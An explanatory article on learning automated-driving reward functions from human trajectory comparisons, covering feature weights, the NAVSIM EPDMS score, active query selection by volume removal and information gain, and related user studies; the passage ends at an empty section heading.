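# Learning driving objectives from human comparisons of trajectories

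## Driving objectives, hand-written costs and trajectory comparisons

Learning a driving objective from comparisons means working out how an automated car should drive by showing people two trajectories in the same scene and asking which is better. A trajectory is the path and speed of a vehicle over a few seconds, whether a program planned it, a simulator produced it or a sensor recorded it. The car whose driving is being judged is called the ego vehicle. With enough answers, a program can fit a reward function, a rule that gives any trajectory a number, with higher numbers for the driving that people prefer. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

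Engineers still usually write such a rule by hand. They choose what to measure, decide how much each measurement counts, and adjust the rule until the car drives acceptably. Researchers began to infer driving rewards from comparisons in 2017, in a toy simulator with a few lanes and one other car. By 2025 and 2026, they were using human ratings and preferences to test and train planners for real traffic. The two approaches overlap, because the comparisons often only set the numbers in a formula whose terms an engineer chose.

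A planner scores candidate trajectories so that it can choose one. PDM-Closed, the program that won the 2023 competition on the nuPlan driving simulator, combines five target speeds with three positions across the lane to produce fifteen candidates. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) describes how it simulates each candidate four seconds ahead and scores it. The car then follows the candidate with the highest score. DrivoR, an end-to-end planner (a neural network that maps camera images and vehicle state directly to a trajectory), learns both to propose candidates and to score them. In *Driving on Registers*, Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) trained one part of the network to propose trajectories and another to predict several subscores for each, such as safety, comfort and progress. The planner combines these into a weighted total and chooses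 the proposal with the highest total. Changing the weights after training changes how the same network drives.

Suppose one candidate trajectory gets further down the road and another leaves more room behind a van. Neither is better on both counts, so somebody has to decide how much distance is worth how much room. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list things that matter in a drive, including progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car, and point out that a designer has to combine all of them into one real number. A ranking of trajectories would be enough if outcomes were certain. When they aren't, the planner has to average over the possible outcomes, so the size of the numbers matters as well as their order.

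### A weighted sum of features

The simplest hand-written reward is a weighted sum. The engineer picks some measured quantities of a trajectory, called features and written φ, gives each a weight w, and adds up:

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Much of the early work on comparisons used one small simulator that shows the road from above. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with three lanes, centred at x = −0.17, 0 and 0.17. Another car follows the same trajectory every time, starting in the right-hand lane and moving into the middle one. Four features measure the ego vehicle's lane keeping, speed, heading and distance from the other car.

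Katz and colleagues print the lane feature as exp(min((x − 0.17)², x², (x + 0.17)²)), which needs a minus sign in the exponent. As printed, the expression is lowest, at 1, on a lane centre and grows as the car drifts away, so a positive weight on it would reward leaving the road. They can't have meant this, since they write that they designed the features so that higher values are better, and they allow no negative weights. Two other papers from the same line of work support this correction. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) has a lane feature that falls exponentially with distance from the lane centre, and *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) gives it as the exponential of −30 times the squared distance to the nearest centre (before a scaling constant).

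The 30 turns out to matter nearly as much as the minus. Halfway between two lanes the distance is 0.085, and the feature has dropped to about 0.81. Without the 30 it would still stand at 0.99, and lane keeping would hardly count anywhere on the road. With both repairs, the four features are:

| Feature | Formula | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | exp(−30d²), where d is the distance to the nearest lane centre | 1, on a lane centre |
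| Speed | −(v − 1)² | 0, at full speed (v = 1) |
| Heading | sin θ | 1, straight along the road (θ = 90°) |
| Other car | −exp(−(7Δx² + 3Δy²)), where Δx and Δy are the gaps across and along the road | close to 0, far from the other car |

These formulas already contain many decisions before anyone has set a weight. In the last one, the constants 7 and 3 stretch the penalised zone lengthwise to suit the shape of a car. The formula gives −1 when two cars are in exactly the same place and about −0.82 when they are level with each other in neighbouring lanes. An ordinary overtaking car therefore receives most of the penalty for a crash for as long as it is alongside.

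The weights then determine how the features trade off against each other. Suppose w = (0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4) for lane, speed, heading and other car, with each feature averaged over the trajectory. A car that overlaps the other one from start to finish loses 0.4 on the collision feature, while a car that stands still throughout loses 0.5 on speed. These weights therefore penalize standing still more than overlapping another car for the whole trajectory. Different weights would correct that comparison, but any weighted sum gives a collision a finite penalty, which a large enough gain on other features can outweigh.

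### The EPDMS driving score

NAVSIM, a public benchmark built on recorded city driving, uses a score in which good progress cannot make up for a serious crash. A planner receives sensor data from a recorded scene and returns a four-second trajectory, a simple simulation carries the trajectory out, and a program checks the result against a list of rules. In the first version, which Dauner and colleagues describe, the score was the Predictive Driver Model Score:

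PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

The formula descends from the one inside PDM-Closed, so a planner's own method of choosing became the yardstick for other planners. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, extended it for the second version of the benchmark. Leaving aside for a moment a filter that acts on every term, the extended score is:

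EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

| Term | What it measures | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | Crashes that are the ego vehicle's fault, such as hitting something with its front. One crash with a static object such as a traffic cone gives ½ | 0, ½, 1 |
| DAC, drivable area | Whether every corner of the car stays on lanes, intersections or parking areas | 0, 1 |
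| DDC, driving direction | Distance driven against oncoming traffic within one second, outside intersections: under 2 m gives 1, from 2 m to under 6 m gives ½ | 0, ½, 1 |
| TLC, traffic lights | Whether any corner of the car enters an area closed by a red light | 0, 1 |
| TTC, time to collision | Whether the car, if it held its speed and heading, would stay more than 0.9 seconds from hitting anything | 0, 1 |
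| EP, ego progress | Distance along the route, as a share of what a search with PDM-Closed finds to be safely possible | 0 to 1 |
| LK, lane keeping | Whether the car avoids being over 0.5 m from the lane centre for more than 2 seconds on end, outside intersections | 0, 1 |
| HC, history comfort | Whether acceleration, jerk and similar quantities stay within human-derived limits, counting the 1.5 seconds before the plan starts | 0, 1 |
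| EC, extended comfort | Whether successive plans agree closely in acceleration, jerk and turning | 0, 1 |

The PDMS has one comfort term, C, in place of the last two, and no terms for driving direction, traffic lights or lane keeping.

A trajectory that passes every check and makes 80% of the possible progress scores 15/16, or about 0.94. If it also lingers away from the lane centre, it scores 0.81. If it instead keeps its lane but comes too close to another car, it scores 0.63. If it runs a red light, it scores 0, however well it did otherwise. The averaged terms can offset one another, as in a weighted sum, with lane keeping worth exactly as much as 40 percentage points of progress. But when a multiplied term falls to zero, the other terms can't make up for it. A car whose corner pokes into a red-light area therefore gets the same 0 as a car that hits a pedestrian. If every candidate breaks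 one of these rules, the planner can't use the score to pick the mildest offence.

EPDMS also treats lanes differently from the simulator. The simulator's reward falls smoothly as the car drifts from the lane centre, but under EPDMS a car can stay 0.49 m off centre for the whole four seconds without losing any points.

In their *Supplementary Material*, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain that they set the weights for lane keeping and extended comfort to 2, departing from an earlier version of the score, because these terms are harder to satisfy but less critical. This is reasonable, but it is still an engineer's judgement. They offer firmer evidence for the score as a whole. They ran 83 planners in nuPlan, where each planner keeps replanning as the traffic responds, and found a correlation of 0.89 between a reduced EPDMS and nuPlan's own score. In the EPDMS test, as in NAVSIM's harder test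 set, the planner also faces artificial follow-up scenes that start near where its first plan would have ended, and the final score is the first-stage result times a weighted average of the follow-ups. But nuPlan's score is also hand-written and closely related to PDMS. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the EPDMS test can replace the nuPlan test, which takes more computation, but much weaker evidence that either score matches what people think of the driving, and later experiments have found disagreements.

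#### The human-reference filter

Each NAVSIM scene comes with a recording of what a human driver did there, and the filter uses it. For every term m:

filter(m) = 1 if the human driver scored 0 on m; otherwise, the planner's own score on m

The EPDMS formula uses these filtered values. The NAVSIM documentation, *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)*, gives the standard reason for filtering: a driver may have to enter the oncoming lane briefly to pass an obstacle, and a planner that does the same shouldn't lose all its points. Cao and colleagues add two cases. In one, a truck hid a traffic light and the dataset wrongly listed the light as red, so the human driver seemed to run it. In the other, the driver took a narrow turn past a parked car, which was safe but broke the time-to-collision limit. In the first version of the benchmark, Dauner and colleagues had already left traffic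 lights out of the PDMS because bad traffic-light data kept making human drivers appear to break the rules.

The rule is cruder than its purpose calls for, because it applies whether or not the planner committed the same kind of violation as the human driver, or did so for the same reason. If the human driver scores 0 for driving direction, the planner scores 1 in that scene, however much it drives the wrong way. A human score of ½ does not excuse any of the planner's violations.

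The filter also depends on the scorer handling the human recording correctly. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software set-up in which it didn't. A numerical fault threw the simulated trajectories, including those of the human recordings, off the road, often by kilometres. The human driver therefore failed the drivable-area, direction and lane checks in almost every scene, and the filter gave every planner full marks on them. A blind test program, which drove straight ahead with no information about other cars, scored 79.6 out of 100, while the replayed human driving scored 74.0. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation, the human driving rose to 88.9 and the blind program fell to 13.3. The fault lay in the numerical software, and on a smaller set of 450 scenes, replacing the faulty solver put the blind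 programs back in last place with the filter still on.

Published scores also need care because the benchmark's maintainers corrected the filter after its release. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks results from before the correction as EPDMS\* to distinguish them from later ones. The score is still widely used. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (November 2026) treats it as the main measure for NAVSIM's second version, and the open-source driving project Autoware describes it, including the filter, in the Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*.

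### What a comparison tells the learner

A trajectory comparison, or query, requires less from a person than any of this. The person sees trajectories A and B in the same scene and picks one. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) explain in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that comparisons are practical because people cannot reliably put a number on how well a robot has done.

Learning from demonstrations uses recordings of people driving to find a reward under which that driving scores best, or nearly so. A person comparing trajectories only has to judge the driving and doesn't need to be able to do it. Bıyık and Sadigh note that what people prefer tends to differ from what they demonstrate, so the two sources can also conflict.

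To get from answers to weights, the learner needs an answer model: the assumed probability that a person picks A, given the rewards of both trajectories. The usual choice is the logistic function, which both Bıyık and Sadigh and Katz and colleagues use:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

When trajectories A and B have equal rewards, the probability that a person chooses A is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 when A's reward is higher by 1, and to 0.95 when it is higher by 3. The model therefore allows for mistakes, which are most likely when the two trajectories are almost equally good.

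This example uses the simulator's four features, in the order lane, speed, heading, other car. Both trajectories run straight, a little off the lane centre. A goes at full speed and gets close to the other car, while B goes at a bit over half speed and keeps well back.

φ_A = (0.9, 0, 1, −0.6)

φ_B = (0.9, −0.2, 1, −0.1)

With the weights from before, w = (0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4), the rewards are:

R_A = 0.27 + 0 + 0.20 − 0.24 = 0.23

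R_B = 0.27 − 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.33

B is better by 0.10, so P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(0.10)), or about 0.475. Under the model, someone with exactly these weights would still choose A almost half the time.

Now suppose the person never makes mistakes and always picks the trajectory with the higher reward. The answer is B. What has the learner found out? The lane and heading values are the same in both trajectories, so they cancel, and R_B > R_A reduces to:

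0.5 × w_other car > 0.2 × w_speed

So the answer shows only that the weight on the other car is more than 0.4 times the weight on speed. The lane and heading weights could be anything. The answer also doesn't show how strongly the person preferred B, since weights of 0.21 on the other car and 0.5 on speed would produce the same answer as weights of 0.5 and 0.01. Narrowing down the weights takes more questions, with trajectories that differ in other ways.

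Noiseless answers, however many there are, can determine the ratios between the weights but not their overall size. If all four weights are multiplied by 10, the rewards become 2.3 and 3.3, and B still has the higher reward. The result of every other comparison also stays the same, because multiplying two rewards by the same positive constant never changes which is larger. Bıyık and Sadigh deal with this by requiring the weight vector to have a length of at most 1.

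In the logistic model, the size of the weights matters because it sets how consistent the person's answers are. Making the weights ten times larger lowers P(A) from 0.475 to 0.27. Summing the features over ten time steps instead of averaging them would have the same effect, so a limit on the length of the weight vector has a definite meaning only once the scale of the features is fixed. With the averaged features in this example and a length of at most 1, the model cannot give either answer a probability above about 63%, whatever the weights.

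That makes each answer weak evidence. The learner keeps a probability for every candidate set of weights. After each answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance that those weights would have produced the answer, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose it starts with two equally likely candidates, the weights above and a more reckless set with 0.1 instead of 0.4 for the other car. If answers were noiseless, an answer of B would rule out the reckless set. Under the logistic model, the same answer raises the first candidate's probability from 50% to about 52%. An answer about a pair of trajectories on which the two candidates disagreed more strongly would have moved it further.

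## The 2017 experiment: choosing which trajectories to compare

Instead of asking people how a car should drive, researchers can record how they drive and copy that. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people would want a car that drives as they do. Fifteen students drove a simulated 9.6-mile track using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. The track included fourteen tasks, such as merging, getting round a slow car and turning at lights. The students later returned as passengers for four tests, each driven in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was their own. They also changed the scenery and smoothed out some of the weaving, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own driving by its jerky steering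 and braking.

After each test, the participants rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers gave each style a defensiveness score, an average of measurements such as following distance, braking distance and turning speed. Overall, participants preferred a style more defensive than their own (p = 0.012), and most seem not to have known it. Depending on the test, 80% to 93% favoured the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their own correctly. The defensiveness of the style they took to be theirs correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they preferred, but at only 0.40 with that of their actual driving.

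The evidence for a general wish for gentler driving is weaker than the p-value suggests. The analysis treated each person's four tests as separate data points, though they aren't fully independent, and six of the fifteen participants never preferred another style to their own. The difference was significant in only two of the four tests. In the test where a slow car forced a lane change, participants on average chose a style less defensive than their own, and one of them, watching a replay of their own driving, remarked that the car left more room than they would have. The study also couldn't determine how defensive anyone wanted the car to be, because it offered only four styles. Still, many of these participants preferred a style that was more or less defensive than their own. A car that copied their driving would be wrong for them, and showing it more of their usual driving wouldn't correct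 it.

Basu and colleagues collected ratings, so their study supports asking people but doesn't show that comparisons are the best way to ask. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, argued for comparisons, partly because some manoeuvres are hard to demonstrate. They also had a program choose which trajectories to compare, because the reward it learns depends on which ones people see. If the other car is always far away, for instance, the program can't learn how much a person minds getting close to it, however many answers the person gives.

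### From one answer to the next question

The method keeps track of candidate weights as in the earlier example, except that the candidates now fill a ball of radius 1. Before the first question, the probability distribution over the ball is uniform, because there is no evidence yet to favour one part over another. Bıyık and Sadigh, who used the 2017 method in their own study a year later, restate it in detail.

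After a few answers, the distribution has no simple formula, so the program works with a sample of weight vectors, 1,000 of them in Bıyık and Sadigh's experiments. It draws them with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, a random walk through the ball. The walk always accepts a step to a more probable weight vector and sometimes accepts a step to a less probable one, so in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its probability. Sadigh and colleagues chose a log-concave distribution, which has a single peak, so the walk can't get stuck on a lower one.

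Next, the program has to produce two trajectories. It could pick them from a stock of recordings, but Sadigh and colleagues had it synthesise them. A comparison consists of a starting state, the actions of the other cars, and two sequences of control inputs (steering and acceleration) for the ego vehicle. The simulator's dynamics turn these into motion one time step at a time:

next state = f(current state, ego vehicle's input, other cars' inputs)

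An optimiser adjusts the inputs until it finds a promising pair of trajectories. Because it never edits the path directly, the simulated car could drive every trajectory it produces, with no sideways jumps or instant stops. The optimiser can still produce trajectories that no sensible driver would choose, and later studies ran into this problem.

Suppose the person never makes a mistake, and write ψ for the features of A minus the features of B. An answer of A then means that w·ψ is positive, and an answer of B means that it is negative. Each question makes a flat cut through the centre of the ball, and the program discards the side that the answer rules out. Since the answer isn't known in advance, the safest choice is a pair whose cut leaves equal volumes on both sides. Ten perfect halvings would leave about a thousandth of the original volume.

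People do make mistakes, so the method removes volume gradually. When the person picks A, each candidate weight vector keeps only a share of its probability, equal to the chance P(A|w) that someone with those weights would have picked A. The rest counts as removed. The program looks for the pair of trajectories that maximises

min( E[1 − P(A|w)], E[1 − P(B|w)] )

where E is the average over the current distribution. Inside the brackets are the volume that an answer of A would remove and the volume that an answer of B would remove. Taking the smaller of the two means that the program judges a question by its less useful answer. After the person replies, the program updates the distribution, draws a new sample and searches again.

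### An update by hand

Four candidates are enough to see how this works. Take the two trajectories from the earlier example, A at full speed and close to the other car, B slower and well clear of it, but sum their features over ten time steps instead of averaging them. The difference between them is then ψ = (0, 2, 0, −5) for lane, speed, heading and other car, so

R_A − R_B = 2·w_speed − 5·w_other car

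Each candidate starts with a probability of 25%, and the person answers B.

| Candidate | Weights (lane, speed, heading, other car) | R_A − R_B | P(B) | Probability after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8) | −3.6 | 0.97 | 37% |
| Balanced | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4) | −1.0 | 0.73 | 28% |
| Hasty | (0.3, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1) | 1.1 | 0.25 | 10% |
| Lane-minded | (0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | −0.6 | 0.65 | 25% |

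The last column is each 25% multiplied by P(B) and divided by the total, 0.65. The hasty candidate's probability has fallen by more than half. The lane-minded candidate's is roughly unchanged because its P(B) was close to the average.

Before the person replied, the program assigned answer B a probability of 0.65. An answer of B would therefore remove a volume of 0.35, and an answer of A would remove 0.65. The question's score was the smaller of the two, 0.35.

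Now suppose the program can choose between two follow-up questions. The first repeats the same pair. The second compares two trajectories far from any traffic. C holds the lane centre at about two-thirds of full speed, while D goes at full speed but rides close to the line between two lanes. C is 1.5 higher than D on the summed lane feature and 1 lower on speed, so R_C − R_D = 1.5·w_lane − w_speed. The program's updated probabilities give C a 0.58 chance of being chosen, so the lane question scores 0.42. The old question now scores only 0.25, because its answer has become easier to predict. The program therefore asks the lane question, which seems sensible because it has learned nothing about lanes yet.

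### What the 2017 tests could show

To test such a method, researchers need to know the true weights. They can choose a weight vector themselves, have a program answer the questions as a person with those weights would, and check how closely the learned weights match. The usual measure, which Bıyık and Sadigh take from the 2017 paper, is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the average learned weights. It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.

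In the example above, the answer raises alignment from 0.83 to 0.90 if the cautious weights are the true ones, but lowers it from 0.97 to 0.95 if the balanced weights are, even though those weights favour B. A single answer can move the average away from the true weights, and the method relies on later answers to correct this.

Sadigh and colleagues report that in the driving simulator their method converged on the desired reward faster than a method that didn't actively choose its questions and one that didn't synthesise its trajectories. They then ran a user study.

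The simulated comparisons only support the conclusion that well-chosen questions find the weights sooner when someone's preferences really are a weighted sum of the chosen features and their mistakes follow the answer model. An artificial respondent meets both conditions by construction, but a real person may meet neither. Because a real person also has no known true weight vector to compare with the learned one, a user study can only check whether people like the driving that the learned weights produce. That check is still useful, and the 2017 study also showed that the whole loop of synthesising a pair of trajectories, getting an answer, updating the estimate and asking again could run with people.

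The volunteers compared cars moving across a picture of a road, so they didn't feel the braking and were in no danger when the gap between cars was small. The simulator had one other vehicle, a few lanes and no pedestrians. The experiment couldn't show whether the same people would give the same answers from the passenger seat, or about a child near a parked van. The group was also too small to show how much preferences vary among the people who would ride in such cars or share the road with them.

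#### The convergence bound

Sadigh and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of questions. In Bıyık and Sadigh's restatement, choosing the best single question each time removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible adaptive strategy, if the program asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For ε = 0.05 the factor is about 3, so 30 questions chosen one at a time would remove at least 95% as much volume as the best adaptive strategy would with 10.

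The proof uses diminishing returns, meaning that a question never removes more volume late in the sequence than it would have earlier. If the perfect strategy takes k questions, some available question must close at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and the program picks one at least as good. After m questions, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^m of the original, which is less than e^(−m/k). Setting m = k·ln(1/ε) reduces the gap to at most a fraction ε of the original.

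The bound holds only under demanding assumptions: the answer model must describe the person correctly, the sample of weight vectors must represent the distribution without error, and the optimiser must find the best question every time. The last condition is hard to meet because the search space has many local peaks, and an optimiser can easily stop on a low one. The bound also applies to the volume removed, not to how close the estimate gets to the person's weights.

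### Two identical trajectories

For any weight vector, P(A|w) and P(B|w) add up to 1. The two expected volumes therefore add up to 1 as well:

E[1 − P(A|w)] + E[1 − P(B|w)] = 2 − 1 = 1

So the smaller one can never exceed ½. Any question whose two answers the program considers equally likely reaches that maximum, and the easiest way to create such a question is to show the same trajectory twice. Every candidate then gives each answer a probability of ½. Whatever the person answers, every candidate loses half its probability, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 restores their original values, so the program learns nothing from a question that gets the highest possible score.

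Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved this for questions with any number of options. The result also makes the convergence bound much less meaningful, because a program that only ever asked people to compare a trajectory with itself would satisfy it.

Trajectories that differ can cause the same problem as exact copies, because a pair's score depends only on the average probability of each answer. If half the candidates predict A with certainty and the other half predict B with certainty, the question scores ½, and its answer would rule out half the candidates. A question also scores ½ if every candidate gives A and B equal probability, but its answer would not help choose between the candidates. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast a person wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. To split the range in half, it asks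 whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but hardly anyone could tell the difference.

Bıyık and colleagues attribute volume removal's success despite this flaw to the optimiser's tendency to get stuck on local peaks, which are often more informative than the worthless global one. An approximation that Bıyık and Sadigh used to speed up the sampling may also have helped. They replaced the logistic function with min(1, exp(R_A − R_B)), which gives both answers a "probability" of 1 when the two trajectories are identical. If a program also used this approximation in the objective, it would calculate that identical trajectories remove no volume and rank them last. The proof of the flaw wouldn't apply, because it requires the probabilities to add up to 1.

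### Information gain

The repair that Bıyık and colleagues propose is to choose the question whose answer should carry the most information about the weights:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0. H(answer) is how unsure the program is about what the person will pick. E[H(answer | w)] is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the candidate weights. A good question therefore has an answer that the program can't predict but the person can give with confidence. If the two trajectories are identical, both quantities equal 1 and the gain is 0.

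Return to the worked example after its first answer, with the program about to choose its second question:

| Next question | Volume score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| A or B again | 0.25 | 0.19 bits |
| C or D (lane centre against speed) | 0.42 | 0.04 bits |
| The same trajectory twice | 0.50 | 0 bits |

The two measures rank the questions in exactly opposite orders. The lane question had looked like a sensible next step, but three of the four candidates give its answers odds between 41:59 and 56:44, so the reply would be mostly noise. A sharper lane question, with a bigger difference between the trajectories, would do better. (With the shortcut in place of the logistic function, the volume scores would be 0.06, 0.04 and 0, in the same order as information gain.)

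The figure of 0.19 bits for asking the same question again is probably too high. The answer model treats each reply as an independent draw, so repetition averages out mistakes. A real person who sees the same pair twice will probably just repeat the earlier answer.

In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 pairs of trajectories from random control inputs and had the program search that pool instead of synthesizing trajectories. They tested 100 randomly drawn weight vectors in each of four environments, including the driving simulator. The program learned the weights faster when it chose questions by information gain than by volume removal. The simulated respondents also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain, especially early on. Volume removal led to more wrong answers than even choosing questions at random.

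Fifteen people then answered questions about the two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into a basket. Each saw 15 questions from each method in random order and rated how easy it was to choose. They found the information-gain questions easier. In the driving task, volume removal more often produced pairs that they couldn't tell apart (p < 0.05). At the end, they compared two trajectories, each optimised for the weights that one of the methods had learned, and tended to prefer the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

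Before the questions began, the participants ranked the features, described in plain words, to encourage them to answer consistently. This probably made both methods look better, because people who have just ranked lane keeping against speed are more likely to judge a trajectory by those features than people who simply watch it. The comparison between the two methods is still fair, since both had the same help, but the study is weaker evidence of how well a weighted sum describes the preferences of people who haven't ranked the features first.

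Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "about equal". Their extended answer model adds a parameter δ, the smallest difference a person can perceive. With δ = 1, someone who sees two identical trajectories says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each of the two 27% of the time. In the simulations, this option reduced wrong answers. It also means that a pair of identical trajectories is no longer the best question under volume removal. Information gain still performed better than volume removal.

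The same measure can be used to decide when the program should stop asking questions. Each question is given a penalty in bits, for instance for the person's time, which is subtracted from its information gain. The program should stop when the result is negative for every available question. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, the lane question in the example above would not be worth asking. The engineer has to choose the penalty because the formula doesn't determine how many bits a person's time is worth.

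### Starting from demonstrations, and asking about regret

Comparisons are slow at the beginning, when the program knows nothing and each reply is worth at most one bit. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, therefore start with demonstrations. Their method, DemPref, uses a few recorded attempts at the task to set the initial distribution, which takes the place of the uniform ball:

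P(w | demonstrations) ∝ exp(β · w·(Φ₁ + … + Φₙ))

Each Φ is the summed features of one demonstration, and β sets how much to trust it. Comparisons then refine the result. In another version, the person chooses between the demonstration and two new trajectories. Their choice replaces the demonstration in the next round, so every question includes at least one trajectory the person has produced or chosen.

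For driving, this brings back part of the problem that Basu and colleagues found. The starting point favours the way people drive, so if they want something else, their answers have to undo it. A low β weakens this effect. The formula also leaves out a normalising term that depends on the weights. As a result, the heading feature, which is high for anyone driving straight along a road, gains weight from every demonstration, whereas in a comparison it would cancel if both trajectories had the same value.

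Palan and colleagues found in simulation that DemPref needed fewer questions than a method that learned from comparisons alone. In their user study, 15 people each spent about half an hour teaching a robot arm a reaching task, and they rated the result higher than that of a method that learned only from demonstrations. Demonstrations on a robot arm are poor because the arm is awkward to steer by hand, a problem that experienced drivers hardly have with a car.

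Maximum-regret querying is meant to distinguish between weights that lead to different driving. Volume removal and information gain are meant to identify the weights themselves, but different weights often lead to the same driving, and telling those apart has no practical use. A maximum-regret program takes pairs of plausible weight vectors and computes the best trajectory for each. It then calculates how much reward a person with one set of weights would lose if the car drove by the other set, and vice versa. It shows the person the two trajectories for which this loss, weighted by how probable the two weight vectors are, is greatest.

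If two candidate weight vectors have the same best trajectory, the regret between them is zero, so the program never asks a question just to tell them apart. Each trajectory it shows is also the best one under some plausible weight vector, whereas random control inputs often produce driving that nobody would want. The drawback is computation, because the program has to solve a planning problem for every weight vector it considers.

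## The 2018 batch study and drivers who accepted collisions

Bıyık and Sadigh found that the 2017 method took an average of 79.2 seconds to choose each comparison in the driving simulator. The person had to wait because the program couldn't start its next search until it had the previous answer. At that rate, 150 questions would involve more than three hours of waiting. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024), the journal version of the 2018 paper, mentions that people in Palan and colleagues' study had raised concerns about the speed.

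Bıyık and Sadigh cut the average wait to about 5.5 seconds per question by choosing ten questions at a time. The person waits just under a minute for each batch and then answers ten questions in a row.

### Successive elimination

The simplest way to fill a batch is to take the ten questions with the highest scores. But similar questions have similar scores, so the top ten may amount to one question asked ten times. Of the four selection methods that Bıyık and Sadigh tried, successive elimination did best overall in their simulations, and they used it with people. It works like this:

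1. Before the first question, the program generates 500,000 random pairs of trajectories. For each pair it computes ψ, the difference in features.
2. It draws 1,000 weight vectors from the current distribution and uses them to give every pair a volume-removal score.
3. It keeps the 200 questions with the highest scores.
4. It finds the two questions whose ψ vectors are closest together and deletes the one with the lower score.
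5. It repeats step 4 until ten questions remain. After the person has answered them, it updates the distribution and returns to step 2.

Suppose the program has to pick two questions out of these five, none of which involves a difference in heading:

| Question | ψ (lane, speed, other car) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2.0, −5.0) | 0.49 |
| 2 | (0, 2.1, −4.8) | 0.48 |
| 3 | (1.5, −1.0, 0) | 0.47 |
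| 4 | (1.4, −1.2, 0.1) | 0.45 |
| 5 | (0, 1.8, −4.4) | 0.46 |

Questions 1 and 2 are only 0.22 apart, so the program deletes question 2. Questions 3 and 4 are now the closest, at 0.24, so it deletes question 4. Of the remaining three, questions 1 and 5 are the closest, so it deletes question 5. That leaves question 1, which sets speed against distance from the other car, and question 3, which sets lane keeping against speed. Choosing the two highest-scoring questions would have left questions 1 and 2, which are almost the same.

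The distance measure does not detect a repeated question when its two trajectories are swapped, because swapping them reverses the sign of every number in ψ. A question with ψ = (0, −2.0, 5.0) is equivalent to question 1, but the program treats the two as far apart and may put both in the batch.

### What batching costs

Within a batch, the program can't use one answer to choose the next question. The first batch is random. Bıyık and Sadigh extend the 2017 bound to the worst case. The highest-scoring question always stays in the batch, because the program only deletes the lower-scoring of two questions. Even if the other nine add no information, the batch is at least as informative as that one question, so the guarantee still holds with ten times as many questions. The 30 questions in the earlier example would become 300.

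In practice the program usually learns something from the other nine. Bıyık and Sadigh tested this on an artificial problem with no vehicle, in which the program could set the features directly. The program learned the most per question when it chose questions one at a time, the least when it chose them at random, and an amount in between when it used the batch methods.

Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that the time comparison is not like for like, because the 2017 method synthesised its trajectories with an optimiser while the batch methods searched a ready-made pool. Their figures suggest that most of the saving nonetheless comes from spreading the computation over ten questions. Choosing a batch by successive elimination takes about 55 seconds, and simply choosing the ten highest scores takes 54, so nearly all the time goes on sampling weights and scoring the pool. A program that searched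 the same pool for one question at a time would have to repeat that work for every question, and would take perhaps 54 seconds per question, compared with 79 for the 2017 method.

### Ten people and 150 comparisons each

Bıyık and Sadigh recruited ten people, who each answered 150 driving questions. According to the journal version, the participants were between 18 and 53 years old, had never used the simulator before, and were told to aim for safe and efficient driving. In their online summary, Bıyık and Sadigh illustrate the task with a pink car whose movements are given and an orange car with two possible trajectories. The person says which trajectory they would prefer to follow.

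Most participants ended up with similar weights. Bıyık and Sadigh attribute this to the task, which mainly models natural driving. They also found that about 70 answers were enough for the car to drive safely and sensibly in their test scene.

That test is weak evidence about collision avoidance. Bıyık and Sadigh fixed the car's speed and let the program optimise only the steering, so the speed weight had no effect. The car couldn't brake to avoid a crash or save time by risking one. They also seem to have judged the result by watching it, since the journal version describes the convergence as qualitative.

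Two participants differed from the rest. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The other regarded some collisions as near-misses and thought them acceptable if the car kept its speed. Bıyık and Sadigh report this in a figure caption but don't explain how they learned the participants' reasons.

### What a collision costs in a weighted sum

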